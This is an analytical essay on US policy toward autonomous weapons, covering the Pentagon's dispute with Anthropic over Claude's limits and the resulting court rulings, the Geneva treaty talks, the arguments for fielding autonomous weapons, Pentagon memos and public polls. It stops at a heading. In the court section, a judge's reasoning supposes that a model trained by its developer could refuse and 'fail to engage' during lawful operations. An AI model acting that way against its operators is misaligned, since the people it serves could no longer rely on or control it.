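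In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that it was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

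The practical argument concerns reliability. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most capable models available, "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

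Amodei's claim has some support. Judge Lin listed as undisputed that language models can produce answers that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. But Amodei relied largely on Anthropic's own training and testing, which outsiders can't easily check. His claim also covered only frontier models. A drone that uses narrower software to recognise radars might be much more reliable, or less reliable, and Claude's record wouldn't show which. The Congressional Research Service says the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

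Anthropic had more than practical motives. The company said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". In January Amodei published an essay warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a fear that more reliable models would not relieve.

### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier's limits

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from certain sensitive contracts, or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

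Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His accusation rested on a serious principle, that elected leaders and the law should decide how the country fights. A company that sells artillery shells doesn't get to approve each target. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders face operational uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses.

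The Pentagon could add that the supplier's limit was redundant. An autonomous weapon that ran on Claude would still need testing, a legal review and, if it used lethal force without human supervision, the senior review, in which Michael's office would provide one of the three signatures needed before formal development. Anthropic's supporters could answer that the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive, but can't change a contract without the other side's consent.

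Michael also had two more specific complaints. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to it. Still, a commander might reasonably worry about needing a company's permission in the middle of a battle.

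Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. After a formal designation in early March, Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March about a new draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here", but they reached no agreement.

### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. Lin issued a preliminary injunction in its favour in California on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and that judges should hesitate to manage military purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil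 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's injunction was unaffected because the two orders concerned separate cases, and Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that it was still in force. The Congressional Research Service wrote incorrectly that the D.C. Circuit's refusal undid it.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

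| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get a fair process? | No | Yes, it received prompt notice and a chance to object |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

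Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The judges differed partly over what Anthropic could do to a model the Pentagon was already using. Judge Lin found that the company could not alter a delivered model, switch it off or see how the department used it, and that the ban on autonomous warfare was only a contract term. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department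 could reasonably fear that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Both judges could be right, because a company that can't alter a delivered model can still train its next one to refuse certain tasks. Lin pointed out that the department and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Those tests should catch some refusals but perhaps not all.

Both sides made arguments about reliability, with Anthropic worried that a weapon would attack when it shouldn't and the Pentagon worried that one would fail to attack when it should. The courts judged the government's response to the company's refusal. They did not decide whether Claude could safely select targets, so neither ruling shows whether Amodei was right about the technology.

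Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to penalise an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, as did Catholic theologians who said the company's position conformed with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for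 the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

The dispute also showed the limits of one supplier's refusal. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. A company can keep its own model out of a weapon by refusing, but it can delay the weapon only if no competitor offers a good enough substitute.

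### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind governments in a way that a supplier's contract can't. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The United States has taken part in its discussions of autonomous weapons since 2014, but it opposes a ban and has resisted negotiating new binding law, preferring voluntary commitments. Human Rights Watch reports that a 2021 American proposal for a code of conduct won little support. A broader declaration on responsible military AI, which the United States issued in 2023, had 58 endorsements by November 2024.

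Supporters of a treaty hoped for a breakthrough at the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November to early on 21 November 2026. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reported that Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which drones are widely used, was among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol.

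The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) describes Russia as especially obstructive, with procedural objections that forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

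The ICRC also urged governments to act on a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. In October, 163 states had supported the resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. Anews did not report how the United States voted. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind governments, and even a binding protocol in 2028 would apply only to the countries that joined it. Existing law of war still limits how the United States may use an autonomous weapon, but no treaty specifically on such weapons prevents the Pentagon from approving one.

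## The case for fielding autonomous weapons soon

Supporters of autonomous weapons point out that caution can also get soldiers killed. If a drone loses its radio link and crashes short of an enemy gun, the gun keeps firing, and nobody attributes the resulting deaths to a slow approval process. Supporters expect jamming to cut off remote operators and some attacks to come too fast, or in numbers too large, for people to answer. They also fear that Russia or China will field such weapons first, and they believe that machines could identify targets well enough to spare civilians. Each of these is a reason for more autonomy, but a semi-autonomous or human-supervised weapon would often be enough.

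### Drones that lose their link

The jamming argument has the best evidence because both armies in Ukraine heavily jam radio signals along the front. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, spent six months on a Ukrainian team flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. He called the standard models "highly susceptible" to jamming, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026).

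Software can take over several jobs when the link fails. Under the directive's definitions, only the job in the last row makes a weapon fully autonomous.

| What the drone does without its link | Who selected the target? |
|---|---|
| Finds its way to a chosen place by comparing camera images with a stored map | A person |
| Follows and hits a truck that the operator has marked | A person |
| Loses sight of the marked truck, then finds the same truck again | A person |
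| Searches an area and attacks whatever matches a stored type | The machine |

Most of the Ukrainian evidence concerns drones that follow a marked target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this "target lock" to Business Insider, as reported in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds the target on the video feed and marks it, and the software tracks it through the last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the video, the satellite navigation and the command link. Zhluktenko said that people remain significantly involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing the target.

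A pilot with the call sign Mex used such a drone in the Kharkiv region to hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, according to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*. The technology has spread quickly. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still thought neither side was fielding AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. By July 2026, Trench Art was describing them as everywhere.

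These accounts come largely from people who fly, make or admire the drones, and none compares hit rates with and without the lock under the same jamming. They show that soldiers find the lock useful, but not how much it helps. The lock also fails at times. Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, a profile of a strike drone that uses it, mentions misses when the software did not allow for small obstacles.

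A more basic limit of target lock is that the operator must see the target before the link fails. Militarnyi puts the Hornet's average range for acquiring a target at 300 to 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover in 11 to 18 seconds. If jamming starts five kilometres from the target, the operator never gets to mark it. One answer is a better link. A Ukrainian interviewee in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* said his side had fitted Starlink satellite terminals to its mid-range drones. A steep dive can break the satellite connection, but by then the lock can take over.

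A satellite link during the flight and a target lock during the final dive would solve much of the jamming problem while keeping the weapon semi-autonomous. They would not help against a moving target that is beyond any reliable link and whose position is unknown at launch, because planners can't select it in advance and an operator who has lost the link can't select it when the weapon arrives. A human-supervised weapon would fail too, because its supervisor needs the same link. The radar-hunting drone described earlier is meant for this situation, so jamming is a good reason to want it. But the need is much narrower than the general complaint that enemies jam drones would suggest.

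Some Ukrainian drones may already select targets. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that AI helps select and recognise targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian logistics that Ukrainian units show on video. This is hard to reconcile with Zhluktenko's account, unless the expert meant that the software recognises a vehicle that a person has already chosen. UNN also quoted a warning that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

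Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, is another unclear case. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, Ukraine said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along planned routes, and detonated automatically when they detected their targets. The planners had sent the drones to particular airfields to hit parked aircraft, so the software had little choice of targets.

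### Attacks too fast or too numerous for people

An active protection system guards an armoured vehicle by shooting down incoming projectiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a paper for the Geneva talks, uses the system to explain how a commander can lawfully activate a weapon without knowing which object it will hit. The commander decides beforehand to attack any incoming projectile, and the system must recognise projectiles reliably enough to carry out that decision. The paper distinguishes this from using autonomy to home in on a target that a person has already chosen.

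The example shows that machines must select some targets, but not that they must do so unsupervised. The directive already exempts such supervised defences from the senior review, so the speed argument is strongest for weapons that don't need that review.

Large numbers of attackers create a different problem. On 2 December 2026, Ukraine's air force counted 29 jet-powered drones heading for Kyiv in five hours, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). Most looked like the Geran-5, a Russian drone that flies much like a cruise missile. Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete* (2026) puts its cruising speed at 450 to 600 kilometres an hour and its launch point about 400 kilometres from Kyiv, so the flight would take 40 to 53 minutes. If radar detects the drones early, people have time to decide which to shoot down. A shortage of ammunition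 may be the more serious problem, since Ukraine depends on imported missiles to stop the drones.

A raid many times larger could overwhelm the operators as well. Software that assigns interceptors under human supervision would then be valuable, and such a defence could also fit the exemption. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, suggested starting with air defence and undersea warfare, where civilians are rarely present or are easy to identify, before attempting harder missions.

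For an offensive example, suppose an enemy scatters 100 mobile missile launchers across a province, and each comes out of hiding for a few minutes. No single operator could find and mark them all. Semi-autonomous drones could attack a convoy that the operator had selected as a group, but not launchers that nobody had found yet. A supervised swarm could search for them, but it would need the senior review. A supervisor watching dozens of attacks at once might also have little chance to stop a bad one.

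Supporters can conclude that such supervision is a formality the military could drop with little loss. But unlike a crew under fire, an attacker can usually choose an attack small or slow enough for people to follow. The difficult exception is an attack on launchers that are about to fire. If both sides had faster systems, a crisis could also escalate before their leaders had time to respond.

### What Russia and China may field

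If a rival's autonomous weapons worked, American forces might lose the early battles of a war before they could build their own. A new weapon needs years of engineering, testing and training, so supporters argue that waiting for proof that a rival has succeeded would mean starting years too late.

The public evidence about Russia is suggestive but incomplete. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) describes drones that use stored pictures of the terrain to navigate when Ukraine jams satellite signals. This helps them reach a place but does not choose a target. More striking evidence came from the wreck of a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, found in the summer after it hit a Ukrainian facility. It carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to *Russia’s Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without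 Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026). The missing antenna suggests that no pilot steered the drone to impact, but it doesn't show that the drone picked the facility, because planners could have loaded the location or an image of the building before launch.

After the attack on Kyiv on 2 December, Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Ukrainian jamming had blocked both satellite navigation and radio control, so the drones were hitting the city virtually "at random" on their own guidance (UNN, *Kyiv is being shelled "at random" using an autonomous guidance system*, 2026). According to his account in Adevărul, some drones that cannot identify their target keep searching until they run out of fuel, while others may strike without precise identification. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported that Russia began developing autonomous guidance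 in 2023 and that some of its designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator.

If these accounts are right, Russia has probably used fully autonomous weapons in combat already. The accounts rely heavily on Ukrainian officials and analysts, who are close to the evidence but have reasons to stress the danger. They also give few technical details about how the drones select targets. The United States should not want to copy the weapon they describe. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). A country that tolerates random strikes on a city can field such drones sooner than one that intends to obey the law of war. The attack killed ten people in Kyiv and injured more than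 50, by the later count in UA.News' *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026), but that count does not show how many died because a drone selected the wrong target.

Less is publicly known about China, which is not fighting a war in which outsiders could collect the wreckage of its drones. In 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing or producing them (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). China could comply with such a ban while stockpiling the weapons, then use them if it changed its mind. That gives American planners a reason to worry, but an eight-year-old diplomatic position does not show what China has built.

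Rivalry is a good argument for research, test ranges and starting the senior review early. It doesn't by itself justify fielding, because an unreliable weapon does not become useful when an enemy has one too. The best argument for fielding anyway is that armies learn things in combat that they can't learn on a range. Russia may already be learning this way, since analysts cited by Kryzhanivska believe that its recent daytime attacks serve to train and calibrate autonomous systems. But American forces could gather much of the same data with semi-autonomous drones, by running the target-selection software in the background and comparing its choices with the operator's. They may also need defences against Russian and Chinese drones more than they need autonomous drones of their own.

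### Weapons that might spare civilians

The humanitarian argument is that a machine with good sensors and no fear for its own life could kill fewer civilians than people do. Its fullest official statement is *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, a working paper the United States submitted to the Geneva talks in March 2018. The paper sets out five ways autonomy could help.

| Benefit | One of the paper's examples | Does a machine select the target? |
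|---|---|---|
| Weapons that make themselves harmless | Anti-aircraft rounds that self-destruct if they miss | Not necessarily |
| Better awareness of civilians | AI that searches hours of surveillance video | No |
| Better forecasts of damage | Software that estimates collateral damage in minutes | No |
| More accurate identification and attack | Submunitions that detect and hit individual tanks | Partly |
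| Less need to return fire at once | Guns that shoot down rockets and mortar shells | Yes, in defence |

The paper shows convincingly that computers in weapons can protect civilians. One example is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people still chose the bridge as the target. Lawfare, a website on national security law, observed that the United States bases its position on past "autonomy-related" technologies. Of these, the tank-hunting submunitions come closest to selecting their own targets, because their sensors find individual vehicles after release, but a crew still decides which formation to drop them on.

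The paper also treats accuracy and identification together. It describes a missile that can deliver a small warhead within a metre of its intended target. That accuracy protects people near an enemy truck, but it doesn't protect the people in an ambulance that the weapon has mistaken for one. A weapon that selects its own targets must also identify them correctly, and the paper gives no error rates for identification. The American paper of 2020 addresses this problem more directly, saying that whether to rely on a machine's assessment depends partly on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones.

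Supporters of autonomous weapons have a good answer to those who would ban them because current machines make too many mistakes. *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that it makes little sense to ban a technology for its present faults when it keeps changing. It asked whether the sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians could also help a weapon avoid civilians. They might, but the weapon would also have to deal with enemy soldiers who disguise themselves, a problem the car doesn't have with pedestrians.

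Better identification would help a supervised weapon just as much as an unsupervised one. It could also help people choose targets without any autonomous weapon. The Pentagon opened an investigation after a strike hit an elementary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting experts have since suggested that software could compare planned targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to check.

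The humanitarian argument supports full autonomy only if there are cases where no human can supervise the weapon and the alternative is worse. The radar-hunting drone could be one. If the commander would otherwise bombard the whole area where the radar might be, a drone that searches for it with a small warhead could kill far fewer people, even if it sometimes picked the wrong vehicle. The outcome depends on the drone's error rate and on what the commander would have done without it. A commander who would otherwise have waited for better intelligence might kill more civilians by using the drone.

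### How far the Pentagon has moved

These arguments have begun to change American policy, although none of the documents below approves a fully autonomous weapon. The clearest example is the targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. A new chapter on the future says that fast warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV. The chapter also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

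"May require" leaves the decision open, and the same doctrine warns forces against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. An appendix adds that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking", and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine doesn't explain why the speed of war would require unsupervised weapons, when the monitored AI it also anticipates might be enough. The directive update that President Trump ordered in June would be a more natural place to change the approval rules.

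Hegseth went further in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons dated 28 September, telling officials to treat slow approvals as a danger in themselves. He promised that self-imposed restrictions would not delay protection against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If officials don't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and officials should grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. A corrected copy dated 5 November requires officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction"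 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The memo addresses a real bias, since officials are more likely to face an inquiry for approving a dangerous weapon than for delaying a useful one. But because it makes only refusals and delays harder, it could create a bias toward approval. In February, border officers used a Pentagon laser near El Paso against metallic party balloons they had mistaken for cartel drones, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland*. Their agency had not coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration, which temporarily closed the airspace around the city's airport. People made that mistake, and faster approvals would not have prevented it.

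The memo is also narrower than its language suggests. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's release, says that the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise compromises to public safety. The release doesn't mention the senior review. The memo does not order officials to apply the same reasoning to offensive drones. If they did, the three reviewers would have to justify their caution as well as the weapon's risks.

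The most ambitious change is Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched on 30 September to prepare the Autonomous Warfare Command. He based it on his view that Ukraine showed the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt", not for any one type of drone, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in October to expand or cut systems based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat, MeriTalk reported. That would be a more demanding standard than a manufacturer's demonstration, but some of the evidence could come from combat, whereas the directive requires realistic tests before fielding.

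A memo of 30 November set the project's first deadlines, Vincent reported. Its staff had until 4 December to send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on careers in robotics, and they have until 31 December to confer with Congress about the powers the command would need. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The Army separately plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to National Law Review, but it is unclear from that phrase whether a person would select the targets.

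Support in Congress is doubtful. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command in Section 917 of its draft defence act, but the House version omits it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported discouraging signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee. Start-up money was supposed to come from a separate budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October, according to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*. In Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?*, Justin Logan of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that the Senate's proposed command would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems".

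Accounts differ on how much Trump could do without Congress. Vincent writes that a new combatant command requires authorisation in law. National Law Review says that the president can establish one under existing law and notify Congress, as he did with Space Command in 2019. It adds that the Senate would have to confirm the four-star commander and that the special budget and buying powers may need legislation. In case Congress refuses, the November memo notes that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation could give the new organisation influence over money and people he already controls, but it would not by itself exempt the organisation's weapons from the senior review.

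## Whether fear or ordinary military judgment explains the delay

The Pentagon has never publicly approved an unsupervised autonomous weapon, although it has reasons to want such weapons and no rule that bans them. One possible explanation is that Americans, including members of the military, are afraid of them. A more ordinary explanation is that military buyers judged autonomy as they would any other feature. On this view, commanders want weapons they can predict, remote control has usually been good enough, the software was immature, and some officials believed that policy forbade what it actually allowed.

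Fear and ordinary military judgment are hard to tell apart, because a commander who worries that a drone will attack the wrong vehicle is also afraid of something. But a worry about errors should fade if realistic trials show very few of them, while a dread of machines that kill would not. A moral objection to machine killing would also remain, though people can hold that view calmly and for reasons. An official might also trust a weapon completely and still dread defending it before a Senate committee. That fear of the public's reaction could delay a weapon just as effectively.

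### Reasons not to ask for autonomy

An operator with a working radio link can choose targets through a camera, and target lock lets the drone finish its attack if jamming starts near the end. A programme office that can meet its needs this way has little reason to ask for more autonomy. The semi-autonomous version also avoids the senior review and its six signatures. An official could reasonably choose it for these practical reasons, without fearing autonomous weapons.

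This reasoning doesn't cover the radar-hunting drone, which has to work beyond any reliable link.

Immature technology is also a poor explanation for the delay in the case of radar-hunting drones. CSIS describes the Harpy, a decades-old drone from Israel Aerospace Industries that circles a region for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match its library of enemy radars, and dives onto the source. The manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon. It needs only ordinary software, so the United States could have built a basic version without waiting for modern AI.

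However, the Harpy's existence doesn't show that it would pass American tests. Matching a radar signal doesn't reveal who is standing beside the radar. Immature technology better explains the absence of weapons that must recognise vehicles or people by sight, and the reluctance to use any such weapon near civilians.

Congress can also hold up a weapon even when no one objects to it. The Pentagon began fiscal year 2027 on a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding until 11 December. Until full-year funding passes, programmes due to begin in fiscal 2027 generally can't start, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's defence policy briefing. A new autonomous drone would have to wait too. A late start by itself is therefore poor evidence of fear, though a few months of stopgap funding can't explain the years since 2012.

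### Officials who thought the policy was a ban

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering small drones, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". He thought policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a person had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. CSIS quoted both men and wrote that Pentagon policy contained no such requirement. It added that the news outlet reporting Murray's remarks had also mistakenly called his rule official policy.

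Pelini's mistake matters more for procurement because he writes the requirements. A supervised weapon that defends a base by shooting down drones doesn't need the senior review. An unsupervised one does, but it isn't banned. An officer who believes it is banned won't ask industry for it, so nobody has to refuse it.

Murray's remark is harder to classify. He introduced it with "where I draw the line" and only then said he thought it was well within current policy. He may have held the view himself and assumed the rules matched it. In that case, correcting his reading of the directive would not have changed his view.

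Two remarks are also a small sample. CSIS found it remarkable that a colonel in Pelini's position could be so mistaken nearly ten years after the directive appeared, but it named no weapon that the misunderstanding had stopped.

CSIS also claimed in its article that by 2022 no Pentagon organisation had even tried to take a weapon through the senior review, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the review was. It is weak proof, because nobody would have applied if nobody wanted such a weapon, if those who wanted one thought it was banned, or if they couldn't find out how to apply. The last of these was Scharre's complaint about the 2012 directive.

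Uncertainty about whether software updates would require new reviews also gave programme offices reason to fear the paperwork and stay away. Engineers have to retrain an AI model on new data as the enemy and the surroundings change. CSIS warned that a formidable barrier might become insurmountable if each retraining sent the weapon back through the senior review. It suggested that reviewers approve the procedure for retraining and testing, and specify in advance which new features would need another review.

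The 2023 revision, which added a flow chart and a working group to advise programme offices, provides a rough test of the confusion theory. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, which supports limits on weapons, told Breaking Defense that he thought the revision was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they would now know which criteria to satisfy. If confusion had been the main obstacle, applications should have followed. The Pentagon specialist who said in August 2023 that "we have started that process" may have been referring to an application, but officials no longer comment on individual weapons, so outsiders can't count the applications. The confusion also seems to have continued after the flow chart was added, since the Pentagon was still claiming in June 2026 that its policy had always kept a human in the loop.

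### Four older projects

Decisions about particular weapons are a better test than general remarks, provided that the reasons come from documents written at the time. The Navy withdrew its anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in the 1990s. It might have doubted that the missile would find the right ship, or needed it less after the Soviet Union collapsed, and either reason would be ordinary military judgment. The withdrawal would be evidence of fear only if documents from the time showed that the Navy still needed the missile and trusted it to find its targets.

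The same test applies to LOCAAS, an American project to develop a loitering munition. Officials could have objected to its price or error rate, or preferred a competing weapon, without disliking robots.

In 2007 the Army sent armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Reports that a gun on one had moved unintentionally were later corrected. Even if the original reports had been accurate, they would be little evidence about autonomy, because a gun that moves through a mechanical or electrical fault is dangerous whether a person or software selects the targets. A buyer who rejected the robot for that reason would be making the same kind of safety judgment as one who rejects a rifle that fires when dropped.

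The closest link between public opinion and a specific weapons programme is the case of ATLAS, an Army targeting project. After a public outcry in 2019, the Army reworded its description of the project. The rewording suggests that officials cared how the project looked, but it doesn't show that they cancelled anything or altered the design. Only a comparison of the technical requirements before and after the outcry could show that.

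### What the polls asked

Polls can at least show whether Americans dislike the idea of autonomous weapons. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which the technology think tank ITIF published on 26 February, the day before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic. Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight of AI. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) surveyed 1,120 adult citizens on 20–22 April.

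| Poll | Statement or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF | A person should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 79% agree |
| ITIF | AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | 75% agree |
| ITIF | Research AI-controlled weapons but do not deploy them | 49% support |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Decisions on lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI | 75% agree, 11% disagree, 14% not sure |
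| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI weapons "should ever be allowed to decide on their own" to kill in war | 29% agree, 57% disagree, 14% not sure |
| YouGov | AI weapons will be built regardless, adversaries "will not pause", and what matters is who builds them and why | 60% agree, 12% disagree, 29% not sure |

The answers depend heavily on the wording. In the March poll, three-quarters of respondents wanted meaningful human judgment, but a smaller majority, 57%, opposed ever letting AI weapons decide to kill on their own. The first position is easy to accept because an officer who carefully chose the area and hours for a radar-hunting drone could claim to have exercised meaningful judgment, and Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The second question describes a fully autonomous weapon much more closely, and more than a quarter of respondents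 would allow one.

The ITIF results also seem to reflect more than dread. Three-quarters of respondents said that AI was not yet reliable enough, which is the practical argument Amodei made, and nearly half would continue the research. But 79% also said that a person should always make the final decision, a requirement that would hold however reliable the machines became. Many respondents evidently agreed with both statements. To separate the two views, pollsters would have to ask what respondents would think if the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

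The YouGov statement seems to suggest the opposite, but it combines several claims and mentions adversaries but not human control. A person could agree that rivals will build AI weapons and still want an operator to approve every American strike.

In an experiment published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon's autonomy policy, found that support for autonomous weapons changed with the military need he described to respondents. The experiment is more informative than a comparison between the March and April polls, which differ in too many ways to show that mentioning adversaries caused the gap. If support depends on the military situation, a peacetime poll is a poor guide to what the public would accept in a war that was going badly.

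### Whether opinion has changed a purchase

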